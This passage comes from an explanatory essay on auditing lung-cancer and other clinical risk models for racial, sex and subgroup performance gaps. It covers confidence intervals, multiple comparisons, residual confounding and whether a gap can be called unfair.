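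The method works even if the formula for filling in diagnoses is somewhat wrong, but the confirmed cases must be a random sample. The method also assumes that each patient's recorded group is correct. If a hospital's records mislabel many Black patients, it will produce a narrower confidence interval around an incorrect estimate of the gap.

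## What broad categories and small groups hide

An audit can be unsound even when the labels are correct. A category may combine people a model works well for with people it works badly for, and a group may be too small to measure the model's performance on it.

### Subgroups that cancel out

Suppose a model catches 70% of cancers among White patients, 85% among patients of Chinese descent and 55% among patients of Indian descent. A hospital has 200 Asian patients with cancer, 100 from each background. The model catches 85 + 55 = 140 of their cancers, which is also 70%, so an audit comparing Asian and White patients finds no gap.

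At a second hospital, 160 of the 200 Asian patients are of Indian descent. The same model catches 88 cancers in this group and 34 in the other 40 patients, for a total of 122, or 61%, and the audit finds a gap of 9 percentage points. Neither hospital's figure is close to the model's sensitivity for patients of Chinese descent, and the first hospital's figure is 15 points too high for those of Indian descent.

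Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, looked for such differences in 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department by 201,000 patients. Patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted patients into four broad groups and 26 finer ones, counting people who gave only a broad category as a finer group of their own.

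They tested five risk scores. Two were existing formulas based on age and vital signs. The other three were logistic regressions that the researchers trained to predict hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. They used four performance measures: the AUROC, a related measure that depends on how common the outcome is, the false positive rate, and the false negative rate.

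Movva and colleagues trained three models and compared how much results varied across the four broad groups with how much they varied, on average, across the finer groups inside each one. They made 12 comparisons, covering three outcomes and four measures. In nine of them, results varied more within the broad groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much.

Some of that spread is noise, because small groups give erratic results. The researchers checked this by cutting the broad groups down to the average size of the finer ones, and the same nine comparisons came out the same way. The check is incomplete, though, because some finer groups are far smaller than average. For example, the 250 Cuban patients made 779 visits, of which only about 23 would have led to a return visit at the average rate. It is therefore uncertain whether the spread within groups is the larger one.

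The evidence that differences exist within groups is stronger. For all three outcomes, every broad group contained at least one finer group whose false positive rate differed significantly from the broad group's overall rate, after correction for multiple tests. For the AUROC, there was such a difference in only half of the 12 combinations of broad group and outcome.

Differences in how often the outcomes occurred explain part of this. Brazilian patients, who are counted in the White group in the hospital's data, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of those who were admitted. They made only 0.6% of the White group's visits, so the group's average barely reflects them. The same information could also relate to outcomes differently in different groups. Within three of the four broad groups, the link between a nurse's urgency rating and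 death or intensive care varied among the finer groups, but a single model gives that rating the same weight for every patient.

These results come from one hospital and from models that do not read scans. Nobody can repeat the analysis on the National Lung Screening Trial's data, because the trial's form had one box for all Black participants and one for all Asian participants.

The cutoff between groups matters for body size too. Gaur and colleagues split participants at a body mass index of 25 and found a lower AUROC for Sybil in the lighter group (0.81 against 0.86, p = .05). Zakkar, Perwaiz and colleagues split the trial's participants at 30 in *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* (2026) and found a lower AUROC in the heavier group (0.88 against 0.94). Both results could be right if Sybil works best for people between 25 and 30, whom the first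 split puts with the heavier participants and the second with the lighter ones. But the two studies also used different scans and defined a cancer case differently.

### Categories defined by exclusion

"Non-White" is an especially unstable category because its membership depends on who is in the data. Mickel trained simple models to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, without using race as an input. The model trained on everyone flagged 74% of the Black defendants who reoffended, 51% of the White ones and 42% of the Hispanic ones. An auditor comparing White with non-White defendants would find higher sensitivity for the non-White group if most of its members were Black, and lower if most were Hispanic.

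The choice of categories can also change the model itself. A developer who compares White with non-White people might train on White and Hispanic defendants, while one who compares Black with non-Black people might train on Black and Hispanic defendants. In Mickel's experiment, the model trained on White and Hispanic defendants flagged 36% of the Hispanic defendants who reoffended, while the one trained on Black and Hispanic defendants flagged 47%. Overall accuracy hardly differed, falling between 67.4% and 68.0% for all six models in the experiment.

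The percentages are consistent with a test set that had only 45 Hispanic defendants who reoffended, so the difference between 36% and 47% would be five people. Every model was 100% accurate for Asian and Native American defendants, probably because the test set contained very few of them.

### How precise an estimate from 28 scans is

The lung cancer audit included 28 cancer scans from Black participants, so each detection changes the measured sensitivity for that group by 3.6 percentage points. Venkadesh21's sensitivity for the group was 39%, but one more detection would have made it 43%, and one fewer 36%.

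The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, gives a rough check on the audit's confidence interval:

standard error = √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 28) = 0.092

The 95% interval for Black participants extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 0.21 to 0.57. Gaur and colleagues' bootstrap gave 0.23 to 0.59. For White participants, with 530 cancer scans, the standard error is only 0.020. Precision improves with the square root of the number of scans, so halving the width of the interval for Black participants would require four times as many cancer scans, 112 instead of 28.

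This calculation treats the 28 scans as coming from 28 people, although some people may have contributed more than one. With m scans per person and a correlation of r between the model's results on scans of the same person, the effective number is

number of scans ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The audit does not report how many Black participants the 28 scans came from. The whole dataset averaged about 1.7 scans per person, so two per Black participant is a plausible working assumption.

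| Source of the 28 scans | Effective number | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 28 people, one scan each | 28 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| 14 people, two scans each, correlation 0.5 | 19 | 0.17 to 0.61 |
| 14 people, two scans each, always the same result | 14 | 0.14 to 0.65 |

The interval for White participants starts at 0.65, so in the last case the two intervals would touch and the gap would nearly fail the audit's rule that intervals must not overlap. Even with 28 different people, two or three more detected cancers would have made the intervals overlap.

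The groups that the audit did not assess were much smaller, with eight cancer scans from Native American participants, six from Asian participants, four from Hispanic participants and one from a Native Hawaiian participant. A bootstrap would not have helped. If a model caught all four cancers among Hispanic participants, every resample would also show 100%, and the interval would have no width. Yet a model that catches only half of all cancers would catch all four one time in 16.

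### Why finding no gap does not show equality

Sybil's sensitivity was 16 points lower for Black than for White participants, but Gaur and colleagues did not count this difference as a gap. Its 95% interval runs from 3 points in favour of Black participants to 35 points in favour of White participants, which includes both zero and Venkadesh21's gap of 30 points. The data therefore do not establish that Sybil is equally sensitive for both groups, or even that its gap is smaller than Venkadesh21's.

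An audit of this size will usually miss a moderate gap. Suppose a model really catches 69% of cancers among White patients and 59% among Black patients. With 530 cancer scans from White patients and 28 from Black patients, a standard significance test would detect the difference in about 18% of audits, and the overlap rule would detect it in about 10%. The gap would have to be about 27 percentage points for the standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

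An auditor can support a claim of equality by setting the largest tolerable gap in advance and checking that the gap's whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If a model caught 69% of cancers in both groups, a limit of 10 percentage points would require cancer scans from about 100 Black participants, and a limit of 5 points would require nearly 900.

A very small group can also make a model look excellent. In the part of the trial's data that Zakkar and colleagues used for testing, Sybil's one-year AUROC was 0.991 for Black participants and 0.918 for White participants. Only one scan in the Black group came from a person diagnosed with cancer within a year. The 0.991 means this scan scored higher than about 287 of the group's 290 scans without cancer.

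### Many comparisons

The lung cancer audit made 21 comparisons of AUROC and another 126 of sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds. If the models had no real gaps, counting every p-value below .05 as a finding would have produced about seven false findings. The auditors' stricter overlap rule would have produced perhaps one or two among the 126. They found many more than that, so chance cannot explain most of the gaps, although it could explain any particular one.

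Venkadesh21's racial gap in sensitivity has a p-value of roughly .002 if each scan came from a different person. With three models and three thresholds, there are nine comparisons of sensitivity by race, and the gap is significant at the Bonferroni cutoff of .0056. It is no longer significant if the auditor counts all seven ways of dividing the participants, which give 63 comparisons and a cutoff of .0008. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the same scans appear at every threshold. Still, an auditor who chooses which comparisons to count after seeing the results can get either answer, so the auditor should choose them beforehand.

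Looking for explanations of a racial difference adds more statistical tests. Gaur and colleagues took the ten health and exposure factors that differed most between Black and White participants and compared results by race among people with and without each factor, for up to 20 comparisons. Among participants with high blood pressure, Venkadesh21's AUROC was 0.73 for Black participants and 0.87 for White participants (p = .04). It caught about 3 of the 16 cancers among Black participants with high blood pressure. That leaves about 8 of 12 caught among Black participants without it, close to the rate for White participants.

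With up to 20 comparisons, one contrast this striking could easily arise by chance. The auditors also picked high blood pressure because it was more common among Black participants, without a theory of how it would affect the model. The result is worth testing on other scans, but until then it is weak evidence.

### Finer categories or larger groups

Splitting a category removes the error from averaging different groups together but increases random error, because each group has fewer patients. In the example of the two Asian subgroups, the combined figure of 70% is 15 points too high for patients of Indian descent. An estimate from those patients alone avoids this bias, but with 11 cancers its standard error is also 15 points (√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 11)). With fewer than 11 cancers, the combined figure will typically be closer to the truth than the subgroup's own figure. If the combined figure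 were off by only 5 points, the subgroup would need about 100 cancers before its own figure was typically more accurate.

Finer categories also mean more tests. The 26 groups in Boston, with three outcomes and four measures, allow 312 comparisons for the trained models alone, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance cutoff to .00016. Differences for small groups rarely meet that cutoff unless the model performs much worse for them.

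Some auditors respond by merging small groups. In the lung cancer data, combining the Asian, Native American, Native Hawaiian and multiracial participants would give 21 cancer scans, almost as many as the Black group has. But the merged group would have the same problem as Mickel's "non-White" category, because its makeup would be different in another trial. Combining Asian participants from several trials keeps the category more consistent, though the trials may differ in their scanners and how thoroughly they looked for cancer.

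A multilevel model is a compromise between using a subgroup's own figure and using the broad average. It gives the subgroup's figure a weight that grows with the number of patients:

weight = v ÷ (v + s)

In this formula, v is the variance of the true figures among subgroups and s is the sampling variance. Suppose the average sensitivity is 70% and subgroups typically differ from it by 10 points, so v = 0.10² = 0.01. A model catches three of eight cancers in one subgroup, or 38%. The sampling variance is about 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 8 = 0.026, so the weight is 0.28 and the estimate is 61%. If the model had caught 30 of 80, the weight would be 0.79 and the estimate 44%.

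These estimates are more accurate than the raw percentages on average across many subgroups. They can still be badly wrong for a small group that the model fails, because the method pulls that group's figure towards everyone else's. The auditor also has to estimate how much subgroups differ, which is hard with only four or five subgroups. Reporting the raw counts beside the adjusted figure at least lets a reader see that the 61% was adjusted from three out of eight.

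More patients would reduce the problem without such assumptions. To estimate a sensitivity of 39% to within 5 points either way, an auditor would need scans from about 370 Black participants with lung cancer. During the National Lung Screening Trial, 4.3% of African American participants were diagnosed with lung cancer. At that rate, a new trial would have to give CT scans to about 8,500 Black participants. The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 2,376 and gave CT scans to about half of them.

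### A more diverse cohort in Chicago

Hospital records can supply data on more patients sooner than a new trial can. Zakkar and colleagues assembled data on 11,654 patients of the University of Illinois health system in and around Chicago, most of whom had a history of smoking. The group included 6,447 Black and 3,099 White patients. The researchers could test Sybil's one-year predictions on 4,092 scans from 1,104 of the patients, because the rest lacked a suitable scan or enough follow-up.

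| Test data | Black patients: AUROC (cancer scans) | Comparison group: AUROC (cancer scans) |
|---|---|---|
| National Lung Screening Trial | 0.991 (1) | White: 0.918 (139) |
| Chicago | 0.737 (91) | White: 0.970 (28) |

Sybil's AUROC in Chicago was much lower for Black than for White patients. The lung cancer audit did not find this gap (0.83 against 0.84). The corrected p-value for the Chicago gap was about four in a billion, but the calculation treated every scan as independent. The typical patient had one CT examination, yet the data contain 3.7 scans per person, so the researchers probably counted different reconstructions of the same examination separately. Dividing the numbers of scans by 3.7 raises the uncorrected p-value to about .001, so the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

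It could partly reflect the records. The researchers identified lung cancer from diagnosis codes, which an oncologist checked, and assumed that patients without a code were healthy. If more Black patients were diagnosed at another hospital, some of their scans would be wrongly labeled healthy, and Sybil's high scores for those scans would count against it.

Another study from the same health system reached a different conclusion. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) describes a test on 2,092 first scans from the system's screening programme, where 62% of participants were non-Hispanic Black. The one-year AUROC was 0.94, and the results reportedly remained strong for Black participants alone, though the article gives no separate figure for them. Only 68 participants (3.3%) developed cancer, compared with 8.1% of patients in the larger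 study. The two studies evidently involved different kinds of patients, and their results do not settle how well Sybil works for Black patients in Chicago.

Zakkar and colleagues also built a model that combines Sybil's score with clinical facts. They retrained it on 70% of the Chicago patients and tested it on the rest. Among Black patients in the test portion, the one-year AUROC was 0.67 for the new model and 0.59 for Sybil alone. The test portion included only 28 cancer scans from Black patients, the same number as in the lung cancer audit, and six from all other patients, for whom both models had a perfect AUROC of 1. Sybil scored 0.737 on the full group of Black patients from which this portion came, so its 0.59 here shows how much results can vary in small samples.

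The larger cohort has less detailed records. Zakkar and colleagues had to leave out current smoking status, education and years of hazardous work because the health system did not routinely capture them. The Chicago data can therefore measure a racial gap more precisely than the trial's data but are less useful for explaining it. They also give little information about the smallest groups. At the cohort's average rate of lung cancer, its 210 Asian patients would include about 17 with the disease, and its 68 American Indian or Alaska Native patients five or six.

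## When a gap can be called unfair

A gap shows that a model works less well for one group, but whether the gap is unfair depends on why it exists. Gaur and colleagues addressed this question in the second stage of their lung cancer audit, using part of JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness, and Anti-Bias), an ethical framework for clinical AI that McCradden and colleagues published in 2023. Under JustEFAB, a gap is unfair if it systematically leads to worse treatment for a group because of who its members are rather than clinical need.

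A model that flags large nodules more often than small ones will raise more false alarms in any group whose nodules tend to be larger. A radiologist would also follow up large nodules more often, so clinical need explains the difference. If one group still had more false alarms among people with nodules of the same size, the auditor would need another explanation.

### How the auditors looked for explanations

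For each gap, Gaur and colleagues calculated how common each recorded factor was in the two groups. The factors covered nodules and other features of the scan, smoking, work and past illnesses. The researchers kept the ten factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. For each one, they separated the scans of participants who had the factor from the scans of those who didn't, and compared the two groups again within each set.

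If the gap persisted in either part, they ruled the factor out. If the gap shrank and lost significance in both parts, they treated the factor as a possible confounder, meaning one that could have produced the gap. They then rejected it as a legitimate explanation if it was unrelated to lung cancer risk or was linked to the group through biased selection instead of biology.

Of the men, 34% had done hazardous work without a mask, compared with 13% of the women, which might have explained why Sybil performed worse for men. High blood pressure was more common among Black participants than White participants (54% compared with 33%), which might have explained why Venkadesh21 detected a smaller share of cancers in Black participants.

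| Model and measure | Groups | Factor | With the factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil, AUROC | women / men | Hazardous work without a mask | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Venkadesh21, AUROC | White / Black | High blood pressure | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| Venkadesh21, sensitivity | White / Black | High blood pressure | 0.65 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.67 |

Sybil performed equally well for men and women who had worked without a mask, but the gap between men and women remained among participants who had never done so (p < .001). The auditors therefore ruled out working without a mask as the cause of that gap. They also ruled out high blood pressure as the cause of the racial gap, because that gap remained among participants with the condition.

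Sybil's AUROC was 0.07 higher for women than for men overall. When participants were split by height, the gap fell to 0.04 among both taller and shorter participants and was no longer statistically significant in either group. No other split removed the significance in both groups. The auditors did not accept height as an explanation because it has no strong link to lung cancer risk.

Their verdicts were these:

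| Gap | Factor that might explain it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil is less accurate for men | Height, which they rejected | Unfair |
| Venkadesh21 misses more cancers among Black participants | None | Unfair |
| All models raise more false alarms at a lower body mass index | Emphysema, for Sybil only | Less ethically significant |
| Sybil and Venkadesh21 raise more false alarms among people who did not finish high school | None | Unfair |
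| PanCan2b does the same | Age and nodule diameter | Fair |

### The argument in premises

An auditor who moves from these comparisons to a verdict of unfairness relies on four premises.

Premise 1: The gap is real.

Premise 2: The listed factors cover the legitimate explanations.

Premise 3: The trial recorded those factors accurately enough for an auditor to hold them fixed.

Premise 4: Splitting the data by one factor at a time shows whether that factor explains the gap.

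Conclusion: A gap that persists after every split has no legitimate explanation and is therefore unfair.

The first premise is more secure for some gaps than for others. Sybil's gap between the sexes comes from 581 scans with cancer, while Venkadesh21's racial gap depends on just 28 scans from Black participants. The auditors' best defence of the racial gap is that Venkadesh21's confidence intervals did not overlap despite the small sample. The rest of the argument would need checking even if both gaps were certain.

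### How much a factor can explain

A factor can explain a gap only if it is more common in one group and also affects the model's performance. If the factor affects both groups equally, the part of a sensitivity gap that it explains is

difference in how common the factor is × difference in sensitivity with and without it

People with high blood pressure accounted for 57% of the cancer scans from Black participants and 37% of those from White participants, a difference of 20 percentage points. Among White participants, Venkadesh21's sensitivity was 6 points lower for those with high blood pressure than for those without it. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.06 gives 0.012, so high blood pressure explains about 1 point of the 30-point gap.

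*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more general version of this calculation. An auditor weights each person in the data so that the factor becomes as common in the whole population as in the group of interest. If the model's weighted performance across the population matches its performance in the group, the factor explains the gap. The auditor can also measure how much of a gap a factor explains, whereas Gaur and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no.

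The formula supports the paper's conclusion about the factors it tested. None of the ten tested for race explains more than about 2 points of the 30-point gap, and several, such as the age at which people started smoking, would slightly favour Black participants. A 20-point difference in how common high blood pressure was could have explained at most 20 points of the gap, even if the model had caught every cancer in people without the condition and missed every cancer in people with it.

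The choice of factors is harder to defend, because Gaur and colleagues ranked them only by how much they differed between groups, which does not measure how much they affect the model. Nodule size was not among the ten factors for race, although Venkadesh21 assesses only nodules. Among participants who had finished high school, the model caught 74% of cancers when the nodule was wider than 6 mm and 23% when it was smaller.

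About 10% of the cancer scans from those participants showed small nodules. If the share were 30% among Black participants with cancer, nodule size would explain about 10 points of the racial gap. To explain all 30 points, the share would have to be almost 70%, which seems unlikely. The auditors looked for racial differences in nodule size and type but had too few scans from Black participants to draw a conclusion.

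Other possible explanations were not in the data. The trial did not record income, and its questionnaire left out many dusty jobs. The auditors could reasonably reply that nobody can test an unrecorded factor and that a critic who proposes one should provide evidence for it, but such a factor may still explain the gap.

### When the record of a factor is wrong

An auditor can control for a factor only as well as it is recorded in the data. Suppose a model's sensitivity for cancer is 0.80 in patients without a certain factor and 0.40 in patients with it, whether they belong to group A or group B. If 20% of group A's cancer patients and 60% of group B's have the factor, the model's overall sensitivity is 0.72 for group A and 0.56 for group B. The difference in how common the factor is explains the whole 16-point gap.

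Now suppose the records are correct for 80% of patients, whether or not they have the factor. With 1,000 cancer patients in each group, the auditor would find the following:

| Recorded status | Group | Patients | Share who really have the factor | Cancers caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor present | A | 320 | 50% | 192 | 0.60 |
| Factor present | B | 560 | 86% | 256 | 0.46 |
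| Factor absent | A | 680 | 6% | 528 | 0.78 |
| Factor absent | B | 440 | 27% | 304 | 0.69 |

A gap of about 0.14 remains among patients recorded as having the factor and about 0.09 among the others. A record of the factor is less reliable in group A, where the factor is rare. Half of the patients recorded as having it in that group do not have it, compared with one in seven in group B.

Statisticians call this residual confounding, the part of a confounder's effect that remains after adjustment because the confounder was measured badly. Under their rule, the auditors would rule out the factor and call the gap unfair, even though the factor explains all of it. Auditing more patients would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain, because the confidence intervals already do not overlap in either part with 1,000 cancer patients in each group.

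Even quite accurate records leave some of the gap. The last column below shows what remains after reweighting group A to match group B's recorded mix:

| Records correct | Gap, factor recorded as present | Gap, factor recorded as absent | Gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

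At 80% accuracy, adjustment removes only about a quarter of a gap it should remove entirely. These figures assume the error rates are the same in both groups. If the rates differ, adjustment can also make a gap look better explained than it is.

The problem is more serious for some of the audit's factors than for others, and work without a mask is a weak measure of what people inhaled. A bricklayer, whose trade the questionnaire did not list, is counted in the group without this factor, where Sybil's gap persisted. If more men than women in that group had unrecorded dust exposure, it could explain some of the gap.

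Splitting a measurement into two categories also loses information. The auditors divided participants at a height of 68 inches, which most of the men but few of the women exceeded. The men in the shorter group were probably close to 68 inches, while many of the women were well below it. Height could therefore explain some of the gap that remained between men and women in that group.

For high blood pressure, the auditors have a good answer to this objection. If poor records hid three quarters of its effect, as in the example, high blood pressure would account for about 5 points of the racial gap instead of 1. Most of the 30 points would still be unexplained.

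### Splitting by one factor at a time

Several factors can together produce a gap that none of them produces alone. Suppose two unrelated factors each lower a model's sensitivity by 20 points, and each is present in 20% of group A's cancer patients and 60% of group B's. Together they create a 16-point gap between the groups. An auditor who splits the data by one factor at a time still finds an 8-point gap among patients with the factor and among those without it, and so wrongly rules out both factors.

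Gaur and colleagues point out that splitting the data by several factors would leave too few cancer scans in each part, which limits the obvious remedy of holding all the factors fixed at once. This matters less for the racial gap because the ten factors each contribute little, unless they do more harm in combination than separately. Even the three largest contributions add up to less than 5 points.

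The test can also accept a poor explanation when a gap stops being significant only because each part contains fewer people. For example, the auditors concluded that both age and nodule diameter explained PanCan2b's gap in specificity by education, measured at 90% overall sensitivity.

| PanCan2b specificity | Finished high school | Did not finish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
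| Over 61 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 61 or younger | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Nodule wider than 6 mm | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Nodule 6 mm or smaller | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Nodule diameter is a convincing explanation, since the gap shrinks in both parts and reweighting shows that diameter explains about two thirds of it. Age is not convincing, because the gaps of 7 and 10 points are close to the original 9, and by the same reweighting age explains only about 2 points. The confidence intervals overlapped mainly because each part had fewer participants.

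Emphysema is a similar case. Sybil's AUROC was 0.05 lower for participants with a lower body mass index. Splitting participants by emphysema reduced the gap to 0.03 among those with it and 0.04 among those without it. The auditors said emphysema "may have confounded" the gap, but even that cautious claim is a little strong for so small a change.

### When a good model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups differ in their mix of patients. Auditors who look for gaps in sensitivity and specificity usually assume instead that a fair model would have none.

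Suppose there are two kinds of nodule, one with a 10% chance of being cancer and the other with a 50% chance. A model gives every patient the correct probability, and a clinic follows up anyone at 30% or above.

| Group | Patients at 10% risk | Patients at 50% risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 100 of 180 (56%) | 720 of 820 (88%) |
| B | 500 | 500 | 250 of 300 (83%) | 450 of 700 (64%) |

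An audit would show that the model misses far more cancers in group A and raises far more false alarms in group B. Yet no patient's score is wrong, and two patients with the same nodule get the same score in either group. To make sensitivity equal, the clinic would have to use different thresholds for the two groups, or the developer would have to make some scores less accurate.

Venkadesh21's racial gap does not fit this innocent pattern. In the example, the model flags more patients in the group with more cancer, so its sensitivity is higher for that group. In the audit, 15% of scans from Black participants and 10% of scans from White participants came from people with cancer, but the model flagged about 12% of the scans from Black participants and 16% of those from White participants.

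Pfohl and colleagues also discuss checking whether people with the same score have the same chance of disease in every group. The audit's figures allow a rough version of this check. Among the scans that Venkadesh21 left unflagged, about 17 of 166 from Black participants came from people with cancer (10%), compared with about 164 of 4,654 from White participants (3.5%). A low score was therefore less reassuring for a Black participant. The comparison is rough because unflagged scores range from 0 to 0.222, and because how the researchers chose the scans may have affected the cancer rates. In the trial as a whole, the rates were much closer, at 4.3% and 3.9%.

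This is better evidence of a problem than the sensitivity gap alone, but it does not identify the cause. The developers may have trained the model poorly for Black patients. Or the same nodule may carry a higher risk in Black patients for a reason the scan does not show, such as past exposure to smoke or dust. In that case, even the best model that used only scans would underestimate their risk.

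Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe three ways a dataset can lead a model to treat groups differently. A disease can be more common in one group, it can look different on scans, or doctors can diagnose it by different standards. If lung tumours tended to be fainter in one group, for example, a model could miss more of them however well its developers trained it. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that when a disease looks different between groups, a performance gap on its own is not a meaningful measure of bias in the algorithm.

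A difference between groups can be fair or unfair. Breast cancer looks different in men and women partly because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should take that into account. In another example, a disease looks different in two places because doctors in one refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage. A model trained on those scans would learn a local referral policy as if it were a fact about the disease. The two kinds of difference could look the same in the data, so an auditor needs outside knowledge to tell them apart.

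As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased clinic and asking whether the difference would still exist there. This test doesn't always settle whether a gap is unfair. Suppose employers gave Black workers the dustiest jobs, and the dust scarred their lungs in ways that hide tumours on a scan. The scarring is a real clinical factor and would still be there in an unbiased clinic. But its link to race comes from discrimination, not biology, so an auditor would have to make an ethical judgement about whether it excuses the gap.

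Explaining a gap also doesn't show that it is unavoidable. Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjusting for a factor cannot show whether the task is hard or the model was badly trained. Sybil performs worse on scans with emphysema. If emphysema hides tumours, little can be done, but if Sybil was trained on too few such scans, better training could reduce the gap. The auditors would call emphysema a confounder in either case.

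### People the trial turned away

All of these comparisons include only people the trial accepted. Entry required 30 pack-years of smoking, which excluded a larger share of Black smokers than of White smokers. *Evaluation of Revised US Preventive Services Task Force Lung Cancer Screening Guideline* cites a large cohort study in which 17% of Black smokers and 31% of White smokers qualified for screening under the former national criteria, which also required 30 pack-years.

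Potter and colleagues found that even a screening limit of 20 pack-years excluded many people diagnosed with lung cancer and left a marked gap in eligibility between Black and White people. *One size does not fit all* found a smaller difference among lung cancer patients who had smoked. Before their diagnosis, 62% of the African American patients had not met the former screening criteria, compared with 56% of White, Asian and other patients, and chance could explain the difference (p = .496).

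Selection like this can hide a gap. Suppose a model catches 70% of cancers in people with at least 30 pack-years and 50% in lighter smokers, whatever their race. Suppose also that 45% of Black and 75% of White lung cancer patients have at least 30 pack-years. In a trial that accepts only people with at least 30 pack-years, the model's sensitivity is 70% for both groups. In a clinic that screens everyone, it is 59% for Black patients and 65% for White patients. The trial's data don't show this gap because the trial excluded lighter smokers.

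Conversely, a gap found in the trial may be smaller or absent among lighter smokers. The national guideline now requires only 20 pack-years, so American clinics screen people whom the trial would have turned away.

Pfohl and colleagues set out when a model will remain accurate beyond the selected group. In the simplest case, selection depends only on information that the model receives. The model can then learn the right risk for each kind of patient, even if the data contain the wrong mix. The trial, however, selected people partly by smoking history, which affects cancer risk but is not an input to Sybil or Venkadesh21. A nodule that is usually malignant in someone with 50 pack-years might be less likely to be malignant in someone with 20, and the models could adjust for this only as far as smoking leaves traces on the scan.

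Gaur and colleagues think the entry rule helped cause Venkadesh21's racial gap, because it left the developers with few scans from Black participants. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the design of their audit, in which a gap in only one of the two models trained on the trial points to how developers built that model. Only 3.7% of Sybil's training scans came from Black participants, a similarly small share, yet Gaur and colleagues reported no racial gap for Sybil. Sybil also performed worse for men, even though they were the majority in its training data. The comparison between the two models is still inconclusive, because 28 scans are too few to show that Sybil has no racial gap.

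### Acting on an unexplained gap

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still think the auditors were right to warn about the gap. A missed cancer harms the patient whether the cause is the training data, a small nodule or dust at work. On this view, a hospital should not wait for researchers to find the cause before acting, especially when the affected group already has worse outcomes. *Racial inequalities in eligibility and access to lung cancer screening* gives lung cancer survival rates of 21% for Black and 25% for White Americans, and attributes the difference partly to later diagnosis.

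This argument also weakens some of the auditors' reassuring verdicts. They judged it fair that PanCan2b produced more false alarms among less educated participants, because nodule size is a known risk factor. But those participants still go through the additional scans and worry, and the trial didn't cover further tests, so they or their insurers had to pay. A hospital has reason to know which patients bear this burden, even if clinical need justifies it.

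The right response to a gap often depends on its cause. Gaur and colleagues suggest a new screening trial with more non-White participants and, until then, training the model on more altered copies of Black participants' nodules. Extra copies could help if the model had seen too few examples, but they would do little if the missed tumours were harder to see. Another technique trains a model to ignore features linked to race, but Jones and colleagues warn that such methods can make predictions worse when those features carry information about the disease.

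Changing the threshold is an exception, because a hospital can do it without knowing why a gap exists. At the audit's lower threshold of 0.049, Venkadesh21 caught about 23 of the 28 cancers among Black participants, compared with about 11 at 0.222. False alarms in this group rose from about 11 to about 43, an increase of fewer than three for each additional cancer caught. Among White participants, the same change caught about 111 more cancers and added about 1,200 false alarms, or roughly 11 for each additional cancer.

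A hospital could therefore reduce the harm to Black patients by lowering the threshold for everyone, if it could handle the extra follow-up scans. Lowering it only for patients recorded as Black would require far fewer scans. But two patients with identical scans would receive different care because of their recorded race, and a Black patient not recorded as Black would not benefit.

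## Ways to make the inputs better

Hospitals and researchers could improve records of race at several points between patient registration and the final analysis, but each change would fix only some of the errors.

### Asking patients

*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) recommends that patients report their own race, ideally on an online form before their visit. Staff would explain why the hospital wants the information and follow up with anyone who has not given it. Everyone who handles the data would receive training, including the technicians who move it between systems. A doctor or nurse could ask for the information when a patient would rather not give it to a clerk. In one study the paper cites, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk or administrator.

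Self-report removes the errors clerks make when they guess a patient's race from appearance or surname. Self-reported answers can still go out of date, and patients who lack internet access or read little English may never complete an online form.

Tsalidis and colleagues report no test that compared error rates before and after a hospital adopted these practices. They also know of no publicly available training programme, so a hospital would probably have to write its own. The indirect evidence is more encouraging, because it shows that asking people directly fills gaps. At a New York health system they describe, 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on record, and 66.5% of the patients who entered their own answers chose something different from their record, though some of those records may have been blank. In the US military study, nearly all the relatives gave their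 race on a questionnaire, although the medical data lacked it for most of them. Neither comparison shows how much staff training would add.

Letting patients select more than one race should help those of mixed race, provided that staff use the option and the released data include each race selected. In two small surveys, two hospitals whose software already allowed multiple selections had recorded the wrong race for every multiracial patient. The NLST collected multiple selections but released them all under one code.

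Restoring the race boxes that participants originally ticked would let auditors decide whom to count as Black. The data that Gaur and colleagues used include six cancer scans from people recorded with more than one race. If all six came from people who ticked "Black" and another box, including them would increase the Black group from 28 cancer scans to 34. Venkadesh21's sensitivity for that group would then be between 32% and 50%, depending on how many of the six it detected.

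More detailed race categories reduce the error from averaging unlike groups together, but they can make hospitals harder to compare. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project that combines the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Some of its hospitals used over 100 subcategories. Some had a "multiracial" box, while others let patients tick every race that applied. The "multiracial" box doesn't record which races a patient meant, so those records can't be converted to match the others.

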